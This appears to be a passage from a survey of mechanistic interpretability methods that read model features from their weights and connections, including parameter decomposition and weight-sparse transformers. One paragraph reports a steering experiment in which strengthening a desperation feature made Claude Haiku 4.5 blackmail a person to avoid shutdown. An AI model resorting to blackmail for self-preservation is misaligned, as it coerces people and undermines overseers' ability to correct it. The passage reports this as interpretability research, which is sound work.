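The most direct test of whether connections add anything to a feature's description is *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026), a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026. It begins with the prompt "What is the color of grass?", to which the model answers "Green". Two CLT features, A and B, were active on the same token in similar middle layers. Both were most active in computer code about the colour green, and the tokens they promoted most were almost all words for green. Suppressing feature B changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing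 feature A had no effect.

The features' strongest downstream connections, ranked by TWERA, were quite different. Feature A connected to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, such as #6dbe5b. Feature B connected to features for naming colours in various languages, including one that promotes the word "green". This suggested that feature A should matter when a prompt asks for a colour's hex code, a new prediction that the usual descriptions could not support. The prediction was correct. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and suppressed feature A, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

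Goel and colleagues then collected 10 groups of three to five features. The features in each group looked alike by the usual descriptions, but suppressing only one of them changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank each group by how likely each feature was to be that one, and varied the information it received. They repeated each ranking with the features in different orders and scored it by the position of the correct feature:

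normalised rank = (position − 1) / (number of features − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0 and random ranking averages 0.5. The last column converts the scores into average positions in a group of four.

| Information about each feature | Mean normalised rank | Position out of four |
|---|---|---|
| None (random ranking) | 0.5 | 2.50 |
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 | 2.37 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 | 2.34 |
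| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 | 2.14 |
| All three | 0.355 | 2.07 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing. Adding downstream features helped more than adding promoted tokens. Using all the information worked best, but the gain was modest: Opus covered 29% of the distance from random to perfect ranking, compared with 9% when it had only the activating texts.

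Ten groups is also a very small sample. Moving the correct feature in a single group from last place to first would change the mean by about 0.1, more than the whole improvement from adding downstream features to the activating texts. The researchers deliberately chose features that the usual descriptions can't tell apart, so the test provides little evidence of how well those descriptions work in general. They ask readers to treat the note like preliminary results from a colleague at a lab meeting, which seems about right.

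They also give an example from safety research, a test in which an AI model learns that it is about to be shut down and has the chance to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the test and refuses. The researchers found several features related to desperation, but only one had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others led to features for merely discussing it. Strengthening that one feature made Haiku resort to blackmail, and strengthening any of the others had no effect. This is a single case, but a better guess about which feature to test would save a good deal of work in cases like it.

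### Reading SAE features from their weights

Goel and colleagues used CLT features, but researchers can also learn a good deal about ordinary SAE features from their weights. Liu and Deng did this for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B without using any text. They multiplied each feature's encoder vector by the embeddings to see which tokens should activate it, and its decoder vector by the unembedding to see which tokens it promotes.

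A list of tokens counted as meaningful if its top ten tokens were spelled similarly, those tokens had similar embeddings, and the scores were concentrated on a few tokens. A feature that promotes "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust" would do well on all three tests. The spelling test makes this definition narrow, since a feature for a subject with varied vocabulary would probably fail it. Llama-3-70B's classifications of the same lists closely matched the results of these tests.

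In the Gemma models, about a quarter of features passed on the output side, averaged over all layers. The share was high in the first layers, fell in the middle and rose towards the end. The pattern was similar on the input side. This is unsurprising because Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, and the two vectors of a Gemma feature usually point in similar directions.

Llama has separate matrices, and its results differed between the two sides. On the output side, the pass rate rose from close to zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. On the input side, it started very high and was negligible after the first third of the model. Many of Llama's early features detect particular tokens, so someone who looked only at promoted tokens would wrongly conclude that these features mean nothing. The exact percentages depend on Liu and Deng's thresholds, which they chose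 so that half the features in one reference layer would pass each test. The output-side pattern across layers changed little with other thresholds.

To check that the weights predict real effects, Liu and Deng ablated 100 meaningful features per layer on the texts that activated each one most. For comparison, they ablated other features that wrote vectors of similar length at the same token. The meaningful feature had the larger effect on the logit of its top token in 88 to 100% of pairs. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 across the layers tested, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other features. Much of this follows from arithmetic, because they had selected features whose decoder vectors align with particular output tokens. The experiment also shows that later layers don't undo the effect. But they measured only the size of the change, so the results don't confirm that the feature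 raised the logit of its token rather than lowering it.

Most features failed the tests for meaningful tokens, but some of these may affect attention instead, a role that a label made from tokens would miss. Liu and Deng used the weights to find features that should strongly affect where heads in the next layer attend. They then compared the effect of ablating these features with that of ablating comparison features. The change in the relevant attention was typically at least 43 times as large for features that affect where a token attends, and at least 9 times as large for features that affect whether other tokens attend to it. In the Gemma models, features without meaningful tokens tended to be more involved in attention than those with them.

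### Turning connections into descriptions

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) turned such calculations into two automatic methods for describing transcoder features. The first, WeightLens, starts with the tokens whose embeddings have unusually large dot products with a feature's encoder vector. It adds the tokens that describe earlier features whose virtual weights to this feature are unusually large. It then runs the model on each candidate token and keeps only those that activate the feature. Finally, it can add the tokens that the feature promotes.

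The check matters because interference can produce large weights that aren't meaningful. WeightLens treats a weight as meaningful if it is much larger than the others, but the weight from "IN" to "utions" is the largest of its kind and is harmful. Running the model removes such mistakes from the list of activating tokens. The promoted tokens have no similar check, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues warn that they can be noisy.

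WeightLens found tokens that passed the check for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma and Llama, the share was lowest in the middle layers, where features depend more on context. In Gemma, texts written from WeightLens descriptions activated the features at least as well as texts written from conventional descriptions, but the WeightLens descriptions left out more of what the features responded to. This is to be expected if a feature responds to certain contexts as well as to a particular token. The features that WeightLens could not describe tended to have poor conventional descriptions too.

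CircuitLens, the second method, is for features that depend on context. It takes texts that activate a feature and finds which earlier tokens contributed to the activation through attention heads. It then hides the rest of the text from the model that writes the description. One feature in Gemma's layer 12 was active on a confusing variety of words. The tokens CircuitLens isolated showed that the feature responded to things that the text had already mentioned or that words such as "this" and "former" referred back to.

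CircuitLens can also trace which of the next 15 tokens a feature helped to produce. A feature in layer 21 was active on "on" and certain verbs, but it mainly helped the model write phrases such as "the basis of" over several tokens, which a list of directly promoted tokens could not show. CircuitLens then sorts a feature's activating texts by the features and heads that contributed to them, and describes each group separately. In layer 7 it found 4.5 groups per feature on average, so even transcoder features can activate for several reasons.

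These methods improved descriptions of what activates a feature more than descriptions of what it does. When Golimblevskaia and colleagues steered with single features, the effects matched the descriptions poorly for every method they tested, including the conventional ones. They suggest that transcoder features are redundant, like neurons, so changing one at a time has little effect.

### Describing the effect on the output

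Descriptions of SAE features are easier to test by steering. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues compared the usual descriptions with two kinds based on a feature's effects. One kind uses the tokens with the highest and lowest scores in the feature's vocabulary projection. The other uses the tokens whose logits change most when the feature is amplified on 32 random prompts, so it also captures effects through later layers.

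To test a description, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued openings such as "I think", and did the same with two random features. A language model then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the description. For SAE features from Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, it chose correctly 49% of the time with the usual descriptions, 57% with vocabulary projection and 55% with amplification, compared with 33% for guessing. Vocabulary projection captured effects slightly better than amplification here, even though it takes less compute and considers only the direct path to the output. The usual descriptions were generally better at predicting which inputs activate a feature.

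The two kinds of description often complement each other. One feature was active in sentences about business and competition and promoted words about war. Neither description explains much alone, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The researchers compared the two descriptions for 100 features where both had passed their tests. The descriptions were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For the other 46, the output description either added a different aspect or expressed a more general version of the same idea.

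Current practice still gives more weight to inputs. The default instructions in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tell the labelling model to treat activating texts as its main evidence. The model should use promoted tokens only when they show a clear pattern, though a tight cluster of them can override a broader label. This rule is sensible for late layers, but the model gets no information about which other features a feature connects to, which was the evidence that helped most with the look-alike features.

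Descriptions from the output side can also help with features that never seem to be active. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took SAE features that had no known activating text and wrote prompts using the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream but only 9% of those from MLP outputs. A single token after the start marker was often enough. Such prompts are unlike ordinary text, so the features may still play little part in the model's normal behavior.

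## Choosing or training units so that their connections are few

Neurons and learned features both tend to have more connections than anyone can read. A neuron in GPT-2 small may need thousands of inputs, and an account of even a tiny one-layer model included about 8 million virtual weights. An ordinary SAE's loss has no term for connections, so several groups have made simple connections part of the objective. Some choose new axes for a model's activations, or learn dictionaries with few links between them. Others split the model's weights into separate pieces, or train a new model in which most weights are zero.

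### Turning the axes

The mildest approach leaves the network alone and only changes the axes along which one measures its activations. Suppose a layer has activations a₁ and a₂, and the next layer computes

b₁ = 3a₁ + 3a₂

b₂ = a₁ − a₂

Each output depends on both inputs, so there are four connections. If we instead describe the inputs with the axes p = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and q = (a₁ − a₂)/√2, then b₁ = 4.24p and b₂ = 1.41q. This leaves only two connections, and the network still computes the same function.

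These axes are the singular vectors of the Jacobian between the layers, which here contains just the weights 3, 3, 1 and −1. Its singular values, 4.24 and 1.41, measure how strongly each direction affects the next layer. A direction with a singular value of zero has no effect there, so one can discard it even if the activations vary a lot along it.

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) built a method on this idea. They first apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds uncorrelated directions in a layer's activations. They drop directions that hardly vary and rescale the others to have equal variance. Because a real network's Jacobian changes from input to input, they then stack the Jacobians from many inputs into one matrix and use its singular vectors as the new axes. They work backwards from the last layer, since the best axes for one layer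 depend on those already chosen for the layer after it.

The method had some success on small networks. The researchers trained five transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They removed as many connections as they could while keeping accuracy above 99.9%. The new axes needed fewer connections across the attention block than axes from PCA alone in all five models. They needed fewer across the MLP block in only three, and they were not clearly easier to interpret.

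The results were better in five simple image classifiers with two hidden layers of 60 neurons. The new axes always needed fewer connections than PCA, and in one classifier about 25 connections between each pair of layers preserved its accuracy. The new axes also isolated the difference between animals and vehicles in a single direction per layer, while PCA spread it over several. When the researchers set the activation along this direction to its average for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This gives the model part of the answer, but it could help only if the later layers use the direction to tell animals from vehicles.

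The new axes helped less in language models. In GPT-2 small, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80 to 95% of the connections with either set of axes before the loss rose by 0.1, and the new axes had a slight and inconsistent advantage. The advantage was more consistent in TinyStories-1M, a far smaller model, but the researchers did not consider the method good enough there either. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text. Most of the others they looked at had no clear meaning, and they thought SAE features were easier to understand.

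They suspect that the method fails because a rotation provides no more axes than the layer has dimensions, which leaves no room for superposition. Its advantage over an SAE is that it ignores directions the next layer doesn't use. But the Jacobian step took about 24 GPU-hours for GPT-2 small, even with a sample of only 500 sequences.

### Two dictionaries with few links

An SAE does have room for superposition, so one can keep its large dictionary and add a penalty on connections. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for single MLP blocks. They trained one TopK SAE on the block's input x and another on its output y, with a shared loss:

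loss = error in x + error in y + (λ / k²) × sum of |J(i, j)|

Here J(i, j) is how much entry *i* of the output dictionary changes when entry *j* of the input dictionary rises slightly, and k is the number of entries each SAE keeps active.

An example with k = 2 shows why the last term favours few connections. Each active input entry might affect both output entries, with J containing 0.71, 0.71, 0.71 and −0.71, or each might affect just one, with J containing 1, 0, 0 and 1. The squares add up to 2 in both cases, so the overall strength of the connections is the same. But the absolute values add up to 2.83 in the first case and 2 in the second, so training pushes J towards the second, which has two connections instead of four.

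For two dictionaries of 32,000 entries, J has about a billion values per token, far too many to compute. But with k = 32, only 32 × 32 = 1,024 of them can be nonzero, and the researchers derived a fast formula for these. Training a pair of Jacobian SAEs on Pythia-70m took 72 minutes, while one ordinary SAE took 33, so the penalty added only about 9% to the time needed to train two SAEs.

This greatly reduced the number of strong connections. At the best value of λ, the SAEs preserved the model's predictions only slightly less well than ordinary SAEs did, and their labels scored about the same. Higher values made reconstruction worse, almost entirely in the output SAE.

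The connections also passed the test with random networks that labels had failed, so this measure picks up something that the model has learned. Farnik and colleagues found that J had far fewer large values in trained models than in random ones, and that the penalty made more difference in the trained models.

J describes small changes, but it also predicted larger ones. The researchers subtracted 1 from the activations of input entries, which were typically about 2.5. In 97.7% of pairs, the output entry changed by almost exactly the amount J predicted.

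Unlike ordinary SAEs, the pair shows which few input features produced an output feature. (A transcoder doesn't do this within one block, because it replaces the block's neurons instead of connecting two dictionaries.) But J is different for every token, so a feature with few connections on each token may still have many across a large set of texts. Farnik and colleagues also left careful interpretation of linked pairs of features to later work. The method doesn't cover attention, and they tested it only on ungated MLP blocks, one at a time, in models of up to 410 million parameters.

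### Splitting the weights

Both methods use a single set of directions for everything that reads a layer, which may be too restrictive. Imagine a model that represents 1,000 animals as points in a 50-dimensional space of attributes such as size and furriness. One circuit recalls facts about elephants, and another predicts whether an animal will bother someone with allergies. If the dictionary consists of animals, the allergy circuit needs connections to all the furry ones, which could be hundreds. If it consists of attributes, the elephant circuit needs about 50 connections, even if the attributes are the real units and the animals are just common combinations of them.

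Parameter decomposition avoids this choice by splitting the weights instead of the activations, so each piece can have its own directions for reading and writing. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) sets out three aims. The pieces should add up to the original weights (faithfulness), reproducing the model's behaviour on any one input should take as few of them as possible (minimality), and each piece should be as simple as possible.

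A toy case shows how these aims can settle on one answer. Suppose a matrix writes the three features from the earlier example into two dimensions:

| | Korean text | Citations | HTTP requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dimension | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Second dimension | 0.6 | 0.8 | −1 |

Splitting the matrix by rows gives two simple pieces that add up to the original, but Korean text and citations each need both. If each feature occurs alone and equally often, an input needs 1.67 pieces on average. Splitting the matrix by columns gives three pieces that are just as simple and also add up to the original, but each input needs only one. The column split is therefore better on minimality and no worse on the other aims. It also has more pieces than the matrix has rows, so the method can handle superposition. Singular vectors would produce the row split.

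The columns are easy to find here because each feature has its own input. In a trained model, the features overlap in the input too, so researchers have to learn the pieces through optimisation. They have used such methods to recover known mechanisms in toy models with superposition.

The earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, was hard to scale because it stored each piece as a full set of weights, so 1,000 pieces would take 1,000 times the model's memory. The stochastic version gives each piece one direction to read from and one to write to within a single matrix. For an MLP input matrix in GPT-2 small, each piece takes 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million.

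### Removing the pieces in any combination

To check which pieces an input needs, one can remove the others and see whether the output changes. Removing them all at once is a poor test because their effects can cancel. Suppose a decomposition treats 100 pieces as unnecessary on some input, but 50 of them each raise a logit by 0.1 and the other 50 each lower it by 0.1. Removing all 100 leaves the logit unchanged.

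The stochastic method removes random selections of the supposedly unnecessary pieces. If each of the 100 has an even chance of removal, the logit will typically change by about 0.5. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, went further and searched for the selection that does the most damage. In the example, that means removing only the 50 pieces that raise the logit, which lowers it by 5. After training against such selections, the method should mark few important pieces as unnecessary.

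The researchers used this adversarial version to decompose a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, the largest fully decomposed in this way by late 2026. The stochastic version had decomposed only a single layer of GPT-2 small. Under standard training objectives, the adversarial method achieved a better balance of sparsity and accuracy than transcoders. Its pieces were about as interpretable as transcoder features and showed less splitting.

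The clearest gain over SAEs is in explaining attention. An SAE feature can represent what a head moved, but it doesn't show which weights made the head attend where it did. The pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues found usually span several heads. One query piece is active on some forms of verbs such as "is", and together with a particular key piece it detects "it" followed by one of these verb forms.

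The pieces are made of the model's own weights, so one can also edit them. The researchers changed by hand the part of the model that predicts words for emotions, and got the results they expected. In a hackathon project on the same model, *Exploration Fine Tuning with Parameter Decomposition* (2026), the author fine-tuned the model through its pieces. Performance improved as soon as the author switched to a single piece, the one whose description mentioned only German. Both results are encouraging signs that the pieces are real, but they come from one small model.

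In the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers called the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. They may be right, but Llama 3.1 8B is about 120 times as large as the model they decomposed. The method also has to train many pieces for every matrix and repeatedly test the effect of removing them. Someone who needs only one layer's features can train a single SAE instead.

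### Training a model with few weights

The most drastic option is to train a new model that has few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with models that write Python code, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero.

If a step produces the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7 and the rule keeps half of them, the result is 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. The next step can still change the zeros, and any that become large enough are kept. Training starts with all the weights and gradually lowers the share it keeps. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at each point where units read or write.

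With so few weights, a neuron can read from and write to only a few of the stream's coordinates, which the researchers call channels. Spreading a concept over many neurons would use up connections that the model needs elsewhere, so the researchers hope training will give each concept a few units of its own.

One of the resulting circuits decides whether to close a string of text with a single or a double quotation mark. It works as follows:

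1. At the opening mark, the embedding feeds two neurons in the first MLP block. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Each neuron writes its result to its own channel of the residual stream.
3. Much later, an attention head in layer 10 uses the first channel as a key. Its query is about the same everywhere, so at the end of the string it attends to the opening mark.
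4. The head takes its value from the second channel and copies it to the current token. A positive value promotes a closing double mark, and a negative value promotes a single one.

The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a block reads from or writes to a channel. The two neurons and the key and value channels have 41 connections in total, so someone could inspect all of them without first choosing a task. The circuit has no error nodes because it consists of the model's own parts.

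### A prediction about brackets

Another circuit determines whether a list in Python code is nested inside another list and therefore needs two closing brackets. A channel detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages its activation over all the preceding tokens. A second head then checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

Averaging is a poor way to count because the result depends on the length of the input. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. The circuit therefore implies that the model will fail on long nested lists, and the researchers found that it did. They could also make it fail on a simple list by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list, which raised the average. Ordinary dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. The confirmed prediction is stronger evidence than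 the circuit's small size, because it concerns new inputs and the complete model.

The bracket circuit is harder to isolate than the one for quotation marks. Its main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that the simplified account omits have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without knowing the task.

### Smaller circuits at a high price

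The researchers compared sparse and dense models on 20 simple coding tasks they designed. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that still performed well enough. The mask selected which nodes to keep and fixed the rest at their average activation. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model that predicted general code equally well. Ablating only these small circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks.

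Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for training and use as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because modern chips are fast at multiplying large, regular blocks of numbers, while a sparse model's non-zero weights are scattered. Making a model sparser also makes it less capable, although enlarging the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improves both capability and interpretability. The researchers have not got beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect the method ever to produce a frontier model.

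An SAE, in contrast, can explain a model already in use. Gao and colleagues therefore tried to connect their sparse models to existing dense ones with bridges. A bridge is a pair of small learned maps between the two models' activations, one for each direction, placed before every attention and MLP block. Training aims to let either model take over from the other partway through a calculation and still make similar predictions. A bridge is in effect an SAE whose dictionary consists of the sparse model's channels, so its entries are already part of a circuit in that model.

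In a four-layer dense model, the researchers used a bridge to alter the channel that distinguishes double from single quotation marks. The model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. They also altered a channel for lines that should end in a colon, such as those that begin with "while", and the output changed as expected, but less strongly. So some directions carry over to the dense model, but two interventions in a small model can't show that it uses the same circuits.

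### When pruning makes its own circuit

The size comparison has a weakness because the pruning procedure selects any small set of nodes that gives the right answers, and that set may work differently from the full model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on short English stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But the same pruning method could also find circuits for a task the model had never learned.

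In the real task, the model had to follow a man's name with "he" and a woman's name with "she". In the nonsense version, it had to follow them with "is" and "when" respectively. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did the nonsense task with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes, so pruning does find a smaller circuit for real behaviour, but the difference isn't large enough to make a small circuit convincing on its own.

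A test of generalisation gave a similar result. In prompts like "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", the correct continuation is "her". Drori pruned a model using only prompts in which the two names had different genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. When both names had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it must have been matching the first name. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that almost always failed on same-gender prompts.

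Normalisation makes this kind of mistake easier because it scales up whatever remains after pruning, so a few weak contributions can determine the answer. When Drori fixed the normalisation divisors at their full-model values, the circuits became much larger.

Drori attributes these results to the pruning method, not to sparse training itself. They are also weaker evidence against Gao and colleagues' findings than they first appear, because Drori set removed nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful than using averages would. Predictions from the bracket circuit held in the unpruned model, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on pruning alone. The claim that circuits are 16 times smaller does depend on pruning, and someone should repeat the comparison with a stricter test, such as removing parts in any combination, as parameter decomposition does.

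### What a single weight is for

If a sparse model's weights are meaningful, we should be able to describe each one without choosing a task or pruning anything. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this on MLP weights. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for recognising such tokens. The rule is a short Python function, such as one that checks whether the current token is a number.

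They then tested the rule with the weight switched on only where it applies, and again with the weight switched on only where it doesn't. In each case, they computed

share recovered = 1 − (rise in loss / rise in loss with the weight removed everywhere)

A good rule recovers nearly all of the loss increase caused by removing a weight when the weight is active only where the rule applies, and almost none when the weight is active only where it doesn't. Suppose the rule is that the weight matters on numbers, and removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If the weight is active only on numbers, the loss rises by 0.0001, so the rule recovers 0.9 of the increase. If the weight is active everywhere except on numbers, the loss rises by 0.0008, which recovers 0.2. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so it passes the threshold of 0.75. A rule may apply to at most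 half of all tokens, because otherwise a rule that always applies would recover everything.

The language model wrote 100 candidate rules for each weight, and the researchers tested the best one on new text:

| Model | Weights that passed on one new sample | Weights that passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
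| Drori's dense story model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, also dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These figures exclude weights that are exactly zero. Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparse training made reliable rules about six times as common, though nine in ten weights still didn't have one. The method somewhat understates the true share because its rules can only refer to nearby tokens and can't express ideas such as "a person". Rates also differed by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but the order of the four models being studied stayed the same.

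One neuron in Drori's sparse model shows what this adds to the usual description. Judged by its activations, measured before the nonlinearity, it is a detector of speech verbs. It is highest on words such as "announced", "whispered" and "said", and lowest on "is" and "are". It has 86 non-zero input weights, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the largest effects:

| Number of weights | Where they matter | Effect or role |
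|---|---|---|
| 6 | speech verbs such as "said", "roared" and "whispered" | raise the activation |
| 3 | words such as "thought", "believed" and "understood" | lower it |
| 1 | "would" and "could" | lowers it |
| 7 | commas and full stops | contribute to low activations |
| 3 | narrower cases, such as "as" and "called out" | varied |

The activating texts alone would show that the neuron responds to "said" and not to "thought", but the weights also suggest why. Verbs of speaking and thinking occur in similar sentences, so the model probably represents them similarly, and three negative weights keep the neuron from also responding to verbs of thinking. The label of an ordinary SAE feature for speech verbs would not show this active exclusion of similar words.

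The account is less convincing in places. The rule for "would" and "could" failed the test, recovering only 0.27 of that weight's effect, but the researchers included the weight because it resembled the others. They also suggest that the punctuation weights explain much of the neuron's low activation on "is" and "are", which often come just after a comma or full stop. But an MLP neuron handles each token separately, so a weight's effect at a comma can't directly lower the neuron's activation at the next word. The other 66 weights had effects too small to measure reliably, but their combined effect may not be small.

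A rule for when a weight matters also leaves out what the weight contributes to the rest of the calculation. In the quotation-mark circuit, one weight discourages the model from closing a string too early. No rule based on the current token could describe it, and the best one scored −0.98. Allowing rules to look back up to eight tokens raised the score to 0.83. But that rule only identifies the positions inside an open string where the weight has an effect. Someone still has to follow the neuron's output connections to learn that the weight delays the closing mark.

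## What connections can and cannot say about meaning

The rules that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found for single weights refer to tokens such as numbers and commas. Without knowing which tokens the model was processing, they could only have said that a weight matters at some positions and not at others. Every method that describes a neuron by its connections has this limit, which is why Olah argues that we can understand a parameter only if we understand the activations it connects.

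### The same wiring with different words

Suppose a ReLU neuron reads the direction (1, 0) and writes (0, 1). In one model, the embedding of "Eiffel" is (1, 0) and the unembedding column for "Paris" is (0, 1), so the neuron makes "Paris" more likely after "Eiffel". A second model has the same numbers, but the two tokens are "thank" and "you". So a neuron with the same weights and the same connections to other neurons can help produce a fact about a landmark in one model and a polite phrase in the other.

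The embedding and unembedding settle the question because each of their vectors belongs to a particular token. These vectors are still only numbers, and a researcher needs the tokeniser's list to know which one belongs to "Eiffel". Anyone who studies a language model has that list, so the argument rules out only reading meanings from a completely unlabelled wiring diagram. Wang's clustering of attention heads comes closest to attempting this, but Wang learned what one cluster did only by running the model.

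It is harder to say how far the tokens' meaning extends into the middle of a model. Olah mentions attention-only transformers, which have no MLP blocks, as a special case. Their linearity lets researchers describe all their operations in terms of inputs and outputs. In most models, nonlinearities prevent this, so researchers have to work out what the intermediate units represent.

There may be no single correct explanation of a network's behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They knew what the inputs and outputs meant, but still found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and circuits that had several possible interpretations. Larger networks may differ, and further tests could eliminate some candidates, but the result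 is a good reason not to accept an explanation just because it fits.

Activations can also be ambiguous until someone looks at the connections. The two features for green activated on almost the same texts, and only their downstream connections suggested which one would affect the answer.

### Which meaning a connection passes on

Polysemantic neurons cause a different problem, because the weight from one can't show which of its meanings matters to a later neuron. Suppose neuron P has an activation of 1 when an image contains a car or a dog, and a later neuron has a weight of 1 from P. That weight would be the same whether the later neuron used P to help detect cars or to help detect dogs.

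The later neuron's other connections can help. Suppose it also has a weight of −1 from neuron Q, which responds to dogs and boats:

target = ReLU(P − Q)

| Image | P | Q | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boat | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car and boat | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Together, the two weights show that the target detects cars, although neither input neuron does so reliably. But the last row shows that the target misses a car next to a boat. Olah and colleagues make a similar point about InceptionV1, where some dog detectors also carry the car feature. A later layer can still retrieve the dog feature accurately as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

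So the wiring as a whole may be unambiguous even though single connections are ambiguous. This only partly solves the problem, because we still need to know what Q responds to, and Q's own connections are just as ambiguous. Because the connections have to be read together, a short list of a neuron's strongest inputs can also mislead. If the list included P but left out Q, the target would look like a detector of cars and dogs.

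### Reading a code from the weights

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) develops this idea into a theory. It proposes that a network represents a feature by a code, a set of neurons that all perform the same calculation for that feature. A neuron can belong to many codes, but any two codes share few neurons, so the whole set identifies the feature even when no single neuron does.

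In their simplest example, a network has to detect when inputs x₃ and x₆ are both 1. Neurons 4 and 10 each compute

ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1)

which is 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 if either is 0. One neuron would be enough if it had no other job. Using several makes the result more reliable when some of them also respond to other features.

Adler and colleagues designed that network by hand, but they found that training produces similar codes. They trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons to detect whether both inputs were active in at least one of eight particular pairs. The code for the pair of inputs 3 and 11 consisted of six neurons. Neuron 4, one of the six, also responded to three other pairs. Inputs 3 and 4, which were not one of the eight pairs, shared only two neurons, so they produced a much weaker signal, which a neuron with a negative output weight cancelled.

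The researchers could recover the pairs from the first layer's weights alone. Each input has a column of 16 weights, one for each neuron. The researchers took the absolute values of these weights and matched each input to the one whose column correlated most closely with its own. When the network had seen enough data to learn its task well, this method almost always recovered all the pairs. It used no activations or learned dictionary, so it is a counterexample to the claim that polysemantic neurons make connections unreadable.

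*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) provides further evidence from a network with 100 features. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the activation values produced by one feature were placed on the neurons of another feature that used the same number of neurons, the network's strongest output was always the second feature. Which neurons were active mattered more than how active they were. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) adds that a network with more neurons but the same number of non-zero weights has more room to give features sets of neurons that don't overlap.

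All this evidence comes from small networks doing artificial tasks, and most of the networks receive inputs that each have a single known meaning. Adler and colleagues also added an embedding that mixed the inputs. The first layer's weights then looked random, and the codes reappeared only when the researchers multiplied the weights by the embedding. Here too, they needed to know what the inputs meant before they could interpret the connections.

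A deeper layer has no such key. Adler and colleagues suggest treating each weight matrix as a product, W ≈ CD, where D decodes the previous layer's features and C writes them into new codes. They have no general method for finding D after a nonlinearity and suggest that a sparse autoencoder might supply it, so their approach may need the kind of dictionary it was meant to avoid.

It also loses accuracy on a slightly richer task. The researchers trained a network to say whether a string of 128 digits, each 0 or 1, contained four 1s in a row. The network was right about 99% of the time, compared with a little over 92% for a procedure using only the codes they had extracted.

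### Which axes are arbitrary

A code is a set of neurons, so Adler and colleagues still take neurons as the right axes for describing a layer. Other axes would do equally well for the residual stream, but not for neurons, which form a privileged basis. To see the difference in numbers, consider the rotation that turns (a, b) into

(0.8a + 0.6b, −0.6a + 0.8b)

Suppose the stream is (2, 1) and a neuron's input vector is (1, 0), so their dot product is 2. Rotating both gives (2.2, −0.4) for the stream and (0.8, −0.6) for the input vector, and their dot product is still 1.76 + 0.24 = 2. Virtual weights are unchanged for the same reason, so the connections between neurons don't depend on the stream's arbitrary coordinates.

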